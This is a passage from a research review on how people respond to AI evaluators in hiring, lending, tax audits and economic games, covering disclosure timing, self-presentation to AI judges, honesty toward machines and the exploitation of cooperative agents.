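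In their own online experiment with real payments, Irlenbusch and colleagues found that AI evaluation discouraged both sexes from competing. Participants wrote a job application and then decided whether to enter it in a competition that paid well if they won or take a safe alternative. They chose under four kinds of evaluation: a human alone, ChatGPT alone, a human with ChatGPT's advice, and ChatGPT with a human's advice.

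Evaluation by ChatGPT alone reduced applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men, compared with evaluation by a human alone. Involving a human alongside ChatGPT did not eliminate the reluctance to apply. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI hiring systems, but this oversight may not reassure the applicants it is meant to protect.

Most people who withdrew had shown little interest in competing during an earlier task. Evaluators scored every application, including those that participants chose not to enter, so Irlenbusch and colleagues could see who was wrong to stay out. The AI was most likely to deter less competitive women, yet they received the highest scores of any group when the AI alone evaluated them. Competitive men kept applying regardless of who evaluated them, and under human evaluation, those who applied had worse prospects than those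 who did not.

Comparing all four kinds of evaluation side by side may have drawn these participants' attention to the AI more than a real job advertisement would. They were also deciding about a small payment rather than a career.

In a much larger field experiment, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) found little sign that an AI interviewer put people off. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after 30 days, which professional recruiters had not expected.

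Applicants accepted offers at similar rates and rated their interviews similarly whether an AI or a person had interviewed them. The experiment did not separate the effect of telling applicants about the AI from the effect of using it, so some applicants may have performed worse because they knew about the AI. If so, the benefits of the AI interviews outweighed that harm.

### Why the results point in different directions

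The AI's role varied widely across these experiments. The online experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues was the only one in which an AI clearly made the final decision about the people it assessed.

| Study | What the AI did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Talked: sold loans | Far fewer sales after early disclosure |
| Xu and colleagues | Talked: offered loads | Fewer responses, similar willingness to take a load |
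| Tong and colleagues | Assessed and advised employees | Less learning and lower collections under the AI label |
| Keppeler | Identified people to approach | Less interest in the job |
| Avery and colleagues | Evaluated applicants | More completed applications from women relative to men |
| Irlenbusch and colleagues | Evaluated and, in some cases, decided | Fewer applications |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Talked: interviewed applicants | More hires, similar ratings (combined effect) |

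People's expectations of human evaluators help explain why women's reactions to AI differed between the two settings. In technology recruitment, women expected a human to be biased, so an AI offered them an advantage. In the online experiment, people were equally likely to apply whether or not the evaluators would be told their gender. This suggests that they didn't expect much discrimination from human evaluators, and so had little to gain from an AI.

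The effects may differ in size partly because some people lose more than others by walking away. A customer loses nothing by ending an unwanted sales call, while a driver who hangs up may lose a load. The call-centre employees had to keep working whatever they thought of the feedback, and their results fell by only about 5%. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but it would account for how high stakes can strengthen people's preference for a human, as some attitude research suggests, without making many of them leave. For example, a loan applicant may strongly object to an AI and still apply because she needs the money.

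Experience with AI may also matter. Most of these experiments took place before chatbots were common. Xu and colleagues' article appeared in 2026, but YunYou Freight had adopted the human-like speech by December 2022. The newer results are mixed. Jabarian and Henkel's applicants rated the AI interviews much like human ones, but Irlenbusch and colleagues still found some reluctance.

### When and how people are told

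The sales experiment tested the timing of disclosure. Leeuwis reports that the chatbot sold almost as well as proficient staff when it identified itself only after customers had decided whether to buy. It was less successful when it identified itself at the end of the conversation, before the decision.

Late disclosure protects sales because customers have already decided whether to buy. It would also be illegal in some places. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* (2023) gives California as an example of a state that requires voice chatbots to identify themselves. If a lender mentioned its AI only after refusing a loan, the applicant could still consider an appeal, but it would be too late to apply elsewhere first.

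People may also mind an AI more at some stages of a process than at others. Irlenbusch describes research by Adam and colleagues in which customers preferred a human early in a sale, when social contact mattered, but preferred an automated agent when they were giving their contact details. An applicant might similarly accept an AI that collects her documents but object to one that interviews her.

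The wording of a disclosure can matter too. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) studied Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site that began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI in August 2023. After the rule took effect, funding for projects that used AI fell by 39.8% and their number of backers fell by 23.9%, relative to the changes for other projects. A wider turn against AI-made work in the same months could explain part of the drop.

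Projects that relied more heavily on AI lost more. Creators lost less when they gave a detailed, authentic-sounding explanation of how they used AI, but very upbeat wording made the loss worse. In follow-up experiments, Wang and Liang edited real disclosures and asked people whether they would back the projects. Detailed wording made creators seem more competent and less likely to be exaggerating what their AI could do, while enthusiastic wording made people more suspicious.

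Job applicants may want different details than Kickstarter backers did, because applicants are the ones being judged. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a study by Dargnies and colleagues in which workers chose algorithmic hiring significantly more often when they knew that the algorithm ignored gender. They also cite a study by Ip in which the possibility of gender bias deterred qualified women from applying and a gender-blind algorithm brought them back. Telling applicants that an algorithm ignores gender may reassure them without giving them anything to game, since gender doesn't affect the decision.

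## Do people behave differently for an AI judge?

People who know only that an AI will assess them have to rely on their own beliefs about its criteria. In experiments, people who expected an AI judge described themselves as more analytical, wrote longer texts, pasted in more material and sometimes put in less effort. Most of these changes were small, and some of the beliefs behind them were wrong.

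### A more analytical self-description

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran twelve studies with 13,342 people. They found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI rather than a human to assess them. The researchers named this the AI assessment effect.

In Study 1, 513 people imagined applying to a fictional college, which would assess how they approached a task. The researchers told about half of them that an AI would assess them and the rest that a person would, and deliberately said nothing about the task. People who expected an AI agreed more with analytical statements, such as "I would figure things out logically", averaging 6.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.59 for those who expected a person (a difference of 0.44 standard deviations). They agreed less with intuitive statements,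 such as "I would go by what felt good to me", averaging 4.20 compared with 4.82 (a difference of 0.43 standard deviations).

Participants also rated how strongly they believed their assessor would prioritize analytical qualities over intuitive ones. Ratings averaged 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human, a gap of 1.23 standard deviations. Goergen and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the AI's effect on answers passed through this belief. They estimated that it accounted for 0.30 of the 0.41-point rise in analytical answers and 0.35 of the 0.62-point fall in intuitive ones. But the researchers did not randomly assign the belief, so this analysis alone can't show that the belief caused the changes.

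Study 3 added a baseline group, who described how they approach tasks with no mention of an assessment. Their analytical ratings averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 among people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. People therefore adjusted their self-descriptions for either assessor, but more than twice as much for the AI. At least four days later, the participants described themselves again. Those who had switched between a human and an AI assessor changed their answers more than those who had the same kind of assessor twice.

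To see what this could mean for hiring, Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer who accepts anyone with an analytical rating above 6. With that cutoff, 27% of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. This probably overstates the practical effect. People rarely fill in a questionnaire identically twice, so some would have crossed the cutoff even if the assessor had stayed the same. Many employers also hire a fixed number of the highest-ranked candidates, and if everyone raised their ratings equally, the ranking would stay the same.

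The ranking changes when some people adjust more than others. In Study 2, with 1,166 people from a representative US sample, the overall effect was 0.30 standard deviations. It was stronger among younger people, and the researchers could not reliably detect it above the age of about 62. An older applicant could therefore be ranked below a younger one who had tailored her answers. How much people knew about AI, how much they liked it and how often they used it made no significant difference.

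### Changing what people believe about the AI

The next experiments replaced the rating scales with a choice that had consequences. In Study 4, 1,789 people applied to join a research pool by ranking eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, according to how well each described them. The researchers truthfully told them that the ranking would determine whether they got in. The positions of the four analytical attributes add up to a score between 10, if all four come first, and 26, if all four come last.

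Three later experiments used the same task and added a third group. The table gives each group's median score, and a lower score means people presented themselves as more analytical.

| Study | Human assessor | AI assessor | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 16 | none |
| 5a | 20 | 18 | 20 (AI, after questioning their own expectations of it) |
| 5b | 20 | 19 | 21 (AI, after reading that it may value intuition) |
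| 6 | 20 | 18 | 19 (AI first, then a human makes the final decision) |

Moving one analytical attribute up two places produces a drop of two points. The effect sizes for the AI compared with the human ranged from *r* = 0.06 to *r* = 0.15, where 0.1 is conventionally considered small.

Studies 5a and 5b provide the best evidence that a lay belief about algorithms causes the effect, because the researchers tried to change that belief. In 5a, the third group wrote down reasons why their expectations about the algorithm's strengths might be wrong. They then presented themselves much as people did for a human assessor. In 5b, the third group read that it is wrong to think an algorithm can't process emotion and intuition, and wrote down a reason why it might focus on them. This reversed the effect, as they presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people who expected a human assessor.

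The writing exercises also led some people to drop out. In 5a, the third group lost 196 people, compared with 27 and 28 in the other groups. In 5b, it lost 144, compared with 31 and 34. Those who stayed may have been more willing to follow the researchers' suggestions. The instruction in 5b was also so direct that some participants may have treated it as a hint about how to win a place. That would still support the explanation, because they would be adjusting to what they think the AI selects for.

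Study 6 tested a common disclosure, in which an employer says that an AI handles the early stages but a human makes the final decision. This roughly halved the change in the median but did not fully restore applicants' usual self-presentation. Human oversight also did not fully reassure applicants in the competition experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues.

### From questionnaires to real applications

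Much of this evidence is what people say they would do. In Studies 1 to 3 and four further replications, which found effects between 0.22 and 0.72 standard deviations, participants answered questions about imagined applications. The only real consequence of the ranking tasks was entry to a research pool, and participants were still describing themselves when they ranked their own qualities. The effects were also smaller in these tasks than in most of the questionnaires. None of the studies measured whether people solved a problem more analytically when an AI was judging them.

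In a pilot study, Goergen and colleagues collected real job applications on Upwork, a freelancing platform. They advertised two identical jobs planning an actual event, and told applicants for one that an AI would assess them and applicants for the other that a human would. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Across the 278 usable applications, people rated themselves as more analytical for the AI, with an average of 4.41 compared with 4.02 for the human. The difference was 0.25 standard deviations and only just statistically significant.

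The platform did not allow proper random assignment. The researchers invited 1,861 freelancers and 354 applied, so the AI notice may have changed who applied as well as how they described themselves. The form also asked applicants to describe themselves in a way that would convince the AI or the recruiter. This openly invited them to tailor their answers, and few employers would word the question that way.

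Outside the twelve studies, Goergen and colleagues surveyed job applicants in partnership with Equalture, a company that assesses candidates through games. Equalture had not told the applicants who or what would assess them. On a scale from 1 (exclusively human) to 7 (exclusively an algorithm), 1,421 applicants placed the assessor at 4.69 on average. The more strongly they suspected an algorithm, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour.

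That correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for between 1% and 2% of the variation in reported adjustment. The suspicion might not have changed what applicants did, because people who try hard to work out any test might also be more likely to suspect an algorithm. Even so, the survey suggests that an employer can't get natural behaviour just by not mentioning its AI, because many candidates will assume it uses one.

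### Writing for ChatGPT or for a graduate student

People who describe themselves differently for an AI judge may still do the same work. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) studied the work itself in *When an AI Judges Your Work*. In November 2024, they paid 208 people in the United States to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. They randomly assigned each writer to be told that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would judge whether the captions were interesting, effortful and accurate. Each writer earned a fixed $8, plus $1 for every caption ranked in the top 30% for its photograph.

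ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption, using the same written instructions. The assigned grader determined the bonus, but Almog and colleagues could compare the two groups' work using grades from the same graders. The differences between the columns below are therefore effects of telling people who would grade them.

| | Writer expected a graduate student | Writer expected ChatGPT |
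|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average writing time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's average grade, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Students' average grade, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Writers who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote longer ones in less time. Pasting explains the time saved. Captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long to write as those with it, and the time difference between the groups disappeared when Almog and colleagues analyzed the two kinds of caption separately. Pasting doesn't explain the extra length, because the ChatGPT group wrote longer captions whether or not they pasted.

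Pasting is only a rough sign that someone used an outside tool such as a chatbot. When Almog and colleagues asked writers whether they had used something like ChatGPT, 13 said yes. They then offered writers $1 for correctly guessing whether detection software would flag any of their captions, and 29 guessed that it would, including some who had never pasted anything. The instructions did not forbid outside help, so none of this was cheating. Whether people are more willing to deceive a machine is a separate question.

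### Why the graders disagreed

ChatGPT gave lower grades to people who had been writing for ChatGPT, while the graduate students gave them slightly higher ones. The students' preference came mostly from the way they rewarded length. In Almog and colleagues' regression, an extra 100 characters raised a student's grade by about 1 point but ChatGPT's by only about 0.5. The ChatGPT group's captions were 22 characters longer on average, so a rough calculation separates the part of each difference that comes from length:

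students: +0.10 = +0.22 from length − 0.12 from everything else

ChatGPT: −0.27 = +0.11 from length − 0.38 from everything else

With length held fixed, both kinds of grader gave higher grades to the work of people who expected a human to grade it. Almog and colleagues estimate that AI assessment lowered quality by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, depending on the set of grades. The students also gave higher grades to captions that contained pasted text, and the ChatGPT group pasted twice as often. The students' grades for the two groups did not differ significantly among captions with pasted text or among those without it.

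However, holding length fixed creates a problem, because the choice of judge affected length. Someone who writes 250 characters for a graduate student has written more than is usual in her group and may be unusually keen, while someone who writes 250 characters for ChatGPT is average. The people being compared are therefore no longer similar, which probably makes the group that expected a human look better than it should. Holding length fixed also discounts the benefit of length, although a longer caption may be better because it describes more of the picture.

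A buyer receives the captions at the length people wrote them. At that length, ChatGPT gave lower grades to the captions written for ChatGPT, while the students gave them marginally higher grades. The students' 0.10-point difference is less certain than its reported significance suggests, because the simple comparison appears to treat every caption as independent although each person wrote 20. In addition, only two of the three students favoured the ChatGPT group. The experiment shows fairly clearly that an AI judge led people to write longer captions and paste more, but it doesn't establish that the finished work was worse for a human reader.

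Almog and colleagues suggest that people may care more about a human's approval. They asked writers how happy a high score would make them, leaving aside the money. On a five-point scale, writers with a human judge averaged 4.41, compared with 4.09 for writers with ChatGPT. A company may still prefer the AI, since grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with the students.

### Less effort for an AI

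All twelve studies of the AI assessment effect come from one research team. The closest test by other researchers in 2026 is *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, by Abel, Dawi and colleagues, who measured effort as well as beliefs. They recruited 1,491 American volunteers to write messages encouraging people to donate to a food bank. They randomly told each volunteer that either an AI or a group of people would evaluate the messages, and offered some volunteers pay for good messages.

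Volunteers who could earn money spent about 23 seconds less on the message when an AI would evaluate it, out of an average of more than five minutes. Among unpaid volunteers, the difference was only 7 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The pattern was clearer when Abel and colleagues split the volunteers, as planned in advance, by how strongly they supported government spending on food shortages. The less committed half spent 36 to 40 seconds (12–14%) less on the message when an AI would evaluate it, whether or not they could earn money. The more committed half showed no detectable change.

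These volunteers shared the lay belief that Goergen and colleagues found. Those with an ordinary AI evaluator were 9.5 percentage points less likely than those with human evaluators to think that emotional language and relatable anecdotes would earn a good assessment. Abel and colleagues truthfully told another group that they had instructed the AI to consider how sympathetic, moving and relatable each message was. People in that group were 22 points more likely than those with human evaluators to think that emotional language would help, but they did not put in more effort than other volunteers with an AI evaluator.

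This result differs from Studies 5a and 5b, where changing the belief removed the effect, perhaps because the two teams measured different things. Goergen and colleagues measured which qualities people chose to emphasise, which a belief about the AI's criteria could easily change. Abel and colleagues measured how long people worked, which may depend more on whether they expect the AI to recognise good work. Volunteers rated the AI 0.61 standard deviations lower than human evaluators at identifying effective messages. Accounting for that rating reduced the estimated loss of effort by about a quarter, leaving most of it unexplained.

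In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied projects on GitHub, a website where programmers collaborate on software. The projects adopted an AI reviewer in 2025, but human maintainers still made the final decisions. Programmers at first proposed more changes to the code, then later proposed fewer and smaller ones, while automated accounts continued to propose more. Contributors could see the AI's reviews, but they also got faster feedback from it, so these results combine the effect of knowing that an AI is reviewing with the effect of actually using one.

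### When people guess wrong

In both writing experiments, the AI and the humans had the same grading instructions, except in one group where Abel and colleagues changed the AI's. People still expected the AI to favor different qualities in the writing. An AI and a human can apply the same instructions differently, but people couldn't reliably predict how just from knowing which one would judge.

Almog and colleagues suspect that people wrote shorter captions for a graduate student because they thought a human would value concision. But the graduate students rewarded extra length about twice as much as ChatGPT did. If that explanation is right, people who shortened their captions to please a human lowered their own grades.

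A real hiring system may also reward qualities that few applicants would think of. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which language models preferred résumés they had written to equivalent human-written ones in 67–82% of comparisons. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to make the shortlist. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) points out that such a system may favour a candidate for the style of her résumé rather than for her qualifications. Applicants who describe themselves as more analytical would be trying to game a preference that the system may not have, while those who happened to use the employer's model would benefit without trying.

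Applicants who guess wrongly about what an AI favours can harm both themselves and the employer. Suppose an employer uses an AI to find social workers who are warm and perceptive. A good candidate who assumes the AI favours logic may play down those qualities. The employer then gets a less accurate picture of her, and she loses a job she might have won by answering honestly. Goergen and colleagues recommend that organisations check for this effect and correct applicants' beliefs where necessary. Correcting those beliefs is a step towards disclosing the rules, which also helps people who want to game the system.

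### Training an AI to be fair

People may also change their behaviour to influence what an AI learns. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case neither gets anything. Rejecting a low offer costs the second player money, but it may teach the proposer to be fairer.

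WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, in which researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across the experiments, these participants were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when they would not benefit from the AI's training. They behaved the same way when they played again and learned that their choices would no longer train an AI.

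Participants may not have wanted to improve the AI. Kool told WashU that the experiment may have just brought out people's natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair. The amounts were also small, between $1 and $6, while a loan applicant has much more to lose by acting on principle. And nobody in these experiments was trying to get a favourable decision from the AI.

If an organisation tells people that their choices will train a model, they may choose differently, which would change the data the model learns from. They may not immediately return to their old behaviour when the organisation withdraws the notice.

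### Giving up a sure reward because an AI has made a prediction

People's beliefs about an AI can change how they act even when their actions can no longer affect its decision. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about making a choice that someone has already predicted. Box A always contained $1, and Box B contained either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B.

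They learned that an AI had already predicted their choice. Box B contained $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Their choice could no longer change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone.

In the first study, 41% of participants took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined the contents. In a second study of 601 people, the figures were 42–45% for the AI and 15% for a random process. Nobody told participants how accurate the AI was, and no AI was actually making predictions.

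Naito and Shirado explain this by a difference in reasoning. Someone who reasons causally sees that her choice can't change the box and takes both. Someone who reasons evidentially treats her choice as a clue to what the AI predicted, so taking only Box B looks like a sign that it is full. This can make sense if she thinks the AI is accurate enough. Let *p* be the chance that it has predicted her choice correctly:

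expected payment from Box B alone = 3*p*

expected payment from both boxes = 1 + 3(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*

By this reasoning, she should give up the sure dollar only if *p* is above two-thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62–63% on average, slightly below that threshold. Some no doubt put it higher, but people who took one box and people who took both held similar beliefs about its accuracy, so those beliefs can't be the whole explanation.

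The belief also persisted despite contrary evidence. In a further study, participants played five rounds against an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes, and they saw the result after each round. The share who took only Box B fell, but in the last round it was still 31%, about twice the share under the random process. As more participants took both boxes, the AI's prediction was correct more often.

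Naito and Shirado also described a job search in which a company had predicted whether each candidate would attend interviews elsewhere and made offers only to those it expected not to. Its decisions were already final, so a candidate could safely accept another interview. Across this and two similar scenarios, participants gave up the available benefit in 27% of responses when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had made it, and 11% when there was no prediction, which suggests that people were responding to being predicted and not specifically to AI.

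## Are people readier to deceive or exploit a machine?

People lie more when they report to a machine than to a person, at least when nobody can catch them. Americans also take advantage of a cooperative machine more often than of a cooperative human. Both differences shrink in some conditions, such as when people know how their claims will be checked or that a human receives the machine's earnings. Most of these experiments give the machine much less power over people than a lender or employer has.

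### Reporting to a person or a machine

The writers who pasted in more text for an AI judge broke no rule, so we can learn little about honesty from their behaviour. In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018), Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times, usually at home, and report the results. The students earned 2 Swiss francs, about $2, for each winning toss they reported, and nobody could check whether they lied.

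The students reported in one of four ways, using the same words each time. The researchers could not identify individual liars, but they could estimate how much lying there was in each group, because honest reports would average 50% wins. If *p* is the share of tosses reported as wins and *m* is the share of losing tosses misreported as wins, then:

*p* = 0.5 + 0.5*m*, so *m* = 2*p* − 1

| How students reported | Tosses reported as wins | Losing tosses misreported |
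|---|---|---|
| Call to a person | 53.5–54.0% | 7.6% |
| Text chat with a person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Call to a recorded voice | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 61.3–62.0% | 23.4% |

Students reported their wins more honestly to a person than to a machine. About 21% of those reporting to a machine claimed eight or more wins, compared with 8% of those reporting to a person and the 5.5% expected by chance. Claims of six or seven wins, which look more believable, were about equally common in both groups. Maréchal and colleagues think students were more honest with a person because they worried about looking dishonest. It made little difference whether students spoke or wrote, or whether they heard a recorded human voice.

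The researchers paid the students in every group and knew all their names, so neither concern for whoever was paying nor anonymity can explain the difference. The students seem to have found it harder to tell a suspicious story directly to a person.

In a second experiment, new participants first reported a set of tosses under identical conditions, then chose whether to report another set by call or by form. For each extra win they had claimed, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that companies could aim their audits at customers who avoid talking to a person. But some people who claim eight wins are just lucky, and honest people may have many reasons to prefer a form, so choosing the form is weak evidence that any one customer is dishonest.

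These machines were a form and a voice line from 2013 and 2014, not an AI. Biener and Waeber (2024), in *Would I lie to you?*, compared a chatbot with a human. Signs that the other party could think and act for itself made people more honest with a human but not with a chatbot. People were as honest on ordinary online forms as in a chat with a human, whereas in the Zurich experiment there was about twice as much lying on the form as in the chat. Many loan applicants already use a form, and Biener and Waeber's results suggest that a lender who replaced it with a chatbot might get less honest answers.

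People may also tell a chatbot less than they would tell a person, without lying to it. Dolan (2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more about themselves to a chatbot when they believed it was a person (*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*).

In a study of 211 taxpayers, LaMothe and Bobek (2020, reviewed in the online law journal Jotwell) found that people were more willing to lie to tax software than to a human tax professional, because they felt less as though someone was there and thought the lie would be harder to detect. The second reason matters for lenders, because an applicant who expects an AI to check her income against other records may be more careful about lying to it than to a loan officer.

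### When the machine can catch a lie

In *Evading the algorithm*, Mutzner, Oberhauser and colleagues (2023) had 300 people play taxpayers facing an inspector. In each round, participants who underreported gained 5 tokens if the inspector did not check and lost 10 if it did. Those who reported honestly neither gained nor lost tokens. The researchers described the inspector as a human, a simple algorithm or a complex AI that mimics human decisions, but it always followed the same pre-set sequences of inspections, so any difference in reporting came from the label.

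In the first 15 rounds, participants evaded tax 34% of the time with the supposed human, 44% with the simple algorithm and 46% with the complex AI. The extra evasion was a mistake. If *q* is the chance of inspection, the average gain from evading is:

5(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 5 − 15*q*

Evading is therefore worthwhile only if the inspector checks less than a third of the time, and it checked about 40% to 60% of the time. Participants did not know this, but they saw the result of every round.

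Everyone then played two more sets of 15 rounds with the other two inspectors. By the last set, evasion had fallen to 28% with both the human and the complex AI, but was still 34% with the simple algorithm. Some of the initial difference may therefore come from people testing an unfamiliar inspector. Murakami and Taguchi, in *Does machine interaction encourage tax compliance?*, also found that taxpayers complied less with a computer auditor than with a human one.

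Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, tested whether it matters if people know how their claims are checked. They asked 170 students to draw a numbered card in private and report the number. One student in each session won €15 times the reported number, subject to a possible check by either the experimenter or a computer. Larger claims were more likely to be checked, and larger lies were more likely to be penalized. Half of the groups knew these rules, and the others knew only whether the experimenter or the computer would decide.

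Nearly every card was a 2, which was worth €30 to an honest winner. A winner who claimed a 6 had a 40% chance of being caught and paid only €15, and otherwise received €90:

average payment = 0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60

Claiming a 4 would bring an average of €51, so the largest lie paid best. The table shows what the students did.

| Who checked | Honest | Smaller lie | Largest lie |
|---|---|---|---|
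| Human, rules disclosed | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Machine, rules disclosed | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Human, rules hidden | 61% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine, rules hidden | 42% | 11% | 47% |

When students knew the rules, they behaved almost identically with the human and the machine. When the rules were hidden, 18 of 38 students told the machine the largest possible lie, while 9 of 43 told the human the largest possible lie. The share who lied at all did not differ significantly across the four groups. The evidence that hidden rules led to larger lies to the machine than to the human comes from only 39 liars and is barely statistically significant.

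Telling people that an AI is deciding, but not how it checks their claims, could therefore be the worst option for honesty. But the rules these students learned covered checks and penalties, not how to earn a better score, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if a lender disclosed its rules.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People can also exploit a machine without lying to it. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) studied this by comparing how 600 people in Japan and 604 in the United States played two standard games. The US data came from the team's earlier research. Players earned points that the researchers converted into money.

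In the Trust game, the first player can either stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 30 points each if both defect, and more if both cooperate. But each player earns more points by defecting, whatever the other does, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.

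Participants knew whether they were playing with a human or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as humans had in the same role. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States, second player in the Trust game | 75% | 34% |
| Japan, second player in the Trust game | 66% | 56% |
| United States, Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Japan, Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% |

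Americans trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a human (78% versus 74% of first players), and 83% of second players expected it to cooperate. Second players chose after their partner had already trusted them, so they did not risk being betrayed. Most of those facing an AI still took the 100 points. Karpus and colleagues call this algorithm exploitation, meaning a greater willingness to exploit a cooperative machine than a cooperative human.

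In Japan, the differences between human and AI partners were not statistically significant. Karpus and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon is absent there, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Japanese second players cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the AI than with humans, and the analysis combining both games had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one observed. There is better evidence that Japanese participants exploited the AI less than Americans did, though it comes mainly from the Trust game.

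Americans who exploited a partner also felt less guilty if it was an AI than if it was a human, while Japanese participants felt about as guilty either way. On a scale from 0 to 6, the Americans rated their guilt at 1.5 on average after exploiting a human and 0.7 after exploiting an AI. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5. Guilt may have held some people back, but the scores aren't proof of this because they come only from people who exploited their partner, and anyone who expected to feel very guilty had probably cooperated.

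### Who receives the machine's earnings?

No human received the AI's points in those games, so an American who took all 100 deprived nobody of money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) tested how much this matters by asking 899 Americans to choose repeatedly between two ways of splitting money with a partner, one of which paid them more.

Participants chose the more generous split 30% of the time with a human partner. With a machine, they did so about 24% of the time if its earnings went to another participant or to its programmer, 13% if the machine kept the money, and 9% if nobody received it. Knowing that a human would benefit closed roughly 70% of the gap between a human partner and a machine whose earnings went to nobody. The remaining gap of 6 percentage points suggests that people are slightly less generous when the money reaches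 a person through a machine.

Participants who learned nothing about the machine's earnings chose the generous split 14% of the time. Afterwards, 42% of them said they believed that nobody received the money, compared with 18% of people who read the same instructions without playing. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that players adopted the belief partly because it excused their selfishness.

That result affects how to read earlier research, because participants in 132 of the 160 experiments that von Schenk and colleagues reviewed were not told what happened to the machine's earnings. Some of them may have acted selfishly because they assumed nobody would lose money, rather than out of callousness.

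### Cooperation after disclosure

If people cooperate less with machines, a deployer may be tempted to present its machine as human. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, 2019), people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots presented as human got more cooperation than real humans did, but they lost that advantage when people were told they were playing a bot.

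Newer machines can talk to their partners. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds. Some played with humans, and others with agents that were built on large language models and clearly labelled as machines. The researchers instructed the agents to be selfish, to be cooperative, or to be fair by balancing their own interests against the group's.

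People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with humans. They cooperated less with the selfish agents. They also cooperated less with the cooperative agents, exploiting machines that almost always kept their word.

Wang and colleagues found that human cooperation was highest when agents occasionally broke a promise to cooperate, as the fair agents did. This doesn't show that breaking promises helps, because the three kinds of agent differed in other ways too. People who met the fair agents also expected other participants to cooperate with them, and this expectation was the strongest predictor of their own cooperation.

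People still broke their promises to the fair agents more often than to other people, but they also agreed to cooperate with the agents more often. The main results were the same in a version that did not tell participants what their partners were. This suggests that disclosure does not necessarily reduce cooperation much when agents can negotiate, although the experiment tested only one kind of game.

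### From equal partners to lenders and employers

In the cooperation games, the machine can't refuse anyone a loan or a job, whereas a real lender can investigate an applicant's claims, reject her, and sometimes report her for fraud. The experiments with inspections are closer to real lending, although the worst outcome in them was a smaller payment. They give less reason to expect that applicants who understand how an AI checks their claims will lie to it more than to a person.

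A lender also differs from a machine that earns money for nobody, because applicants know that a company could lose money if they lie. The closer comparison is therefore a machine that earns money for a person. But people may feel less sympathy for a bank than for a programmer or another participant, and von Schenk and colleagues did not test a machine that earns money for a large company.

The Trust game fits a borrower better after the loan than before it. The lender decides whether to lend, but once it has paid out, the borrower is in the second player's position and chooses whether to repay. Americans' behaviour in that role might worry a lender that automates everything, though a borrower who defaults faces debt collection and a damaged credit record, and the second player faced no such penalties.

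Ride-hailing offers some evidence from a setting where an algorithm does have power over people. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite research by Liu and colleagues, who found that Uber drivers took more unnecessary detours than conventional taxi drivers during surge pricing, even though Uber tracked its drivers more closely. However, the passengers paid for those detours, and the two groups of drivers were paid differently, so the algorithm may not have been the cause.

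## Why does a scoring rule get worse when people respond to it?

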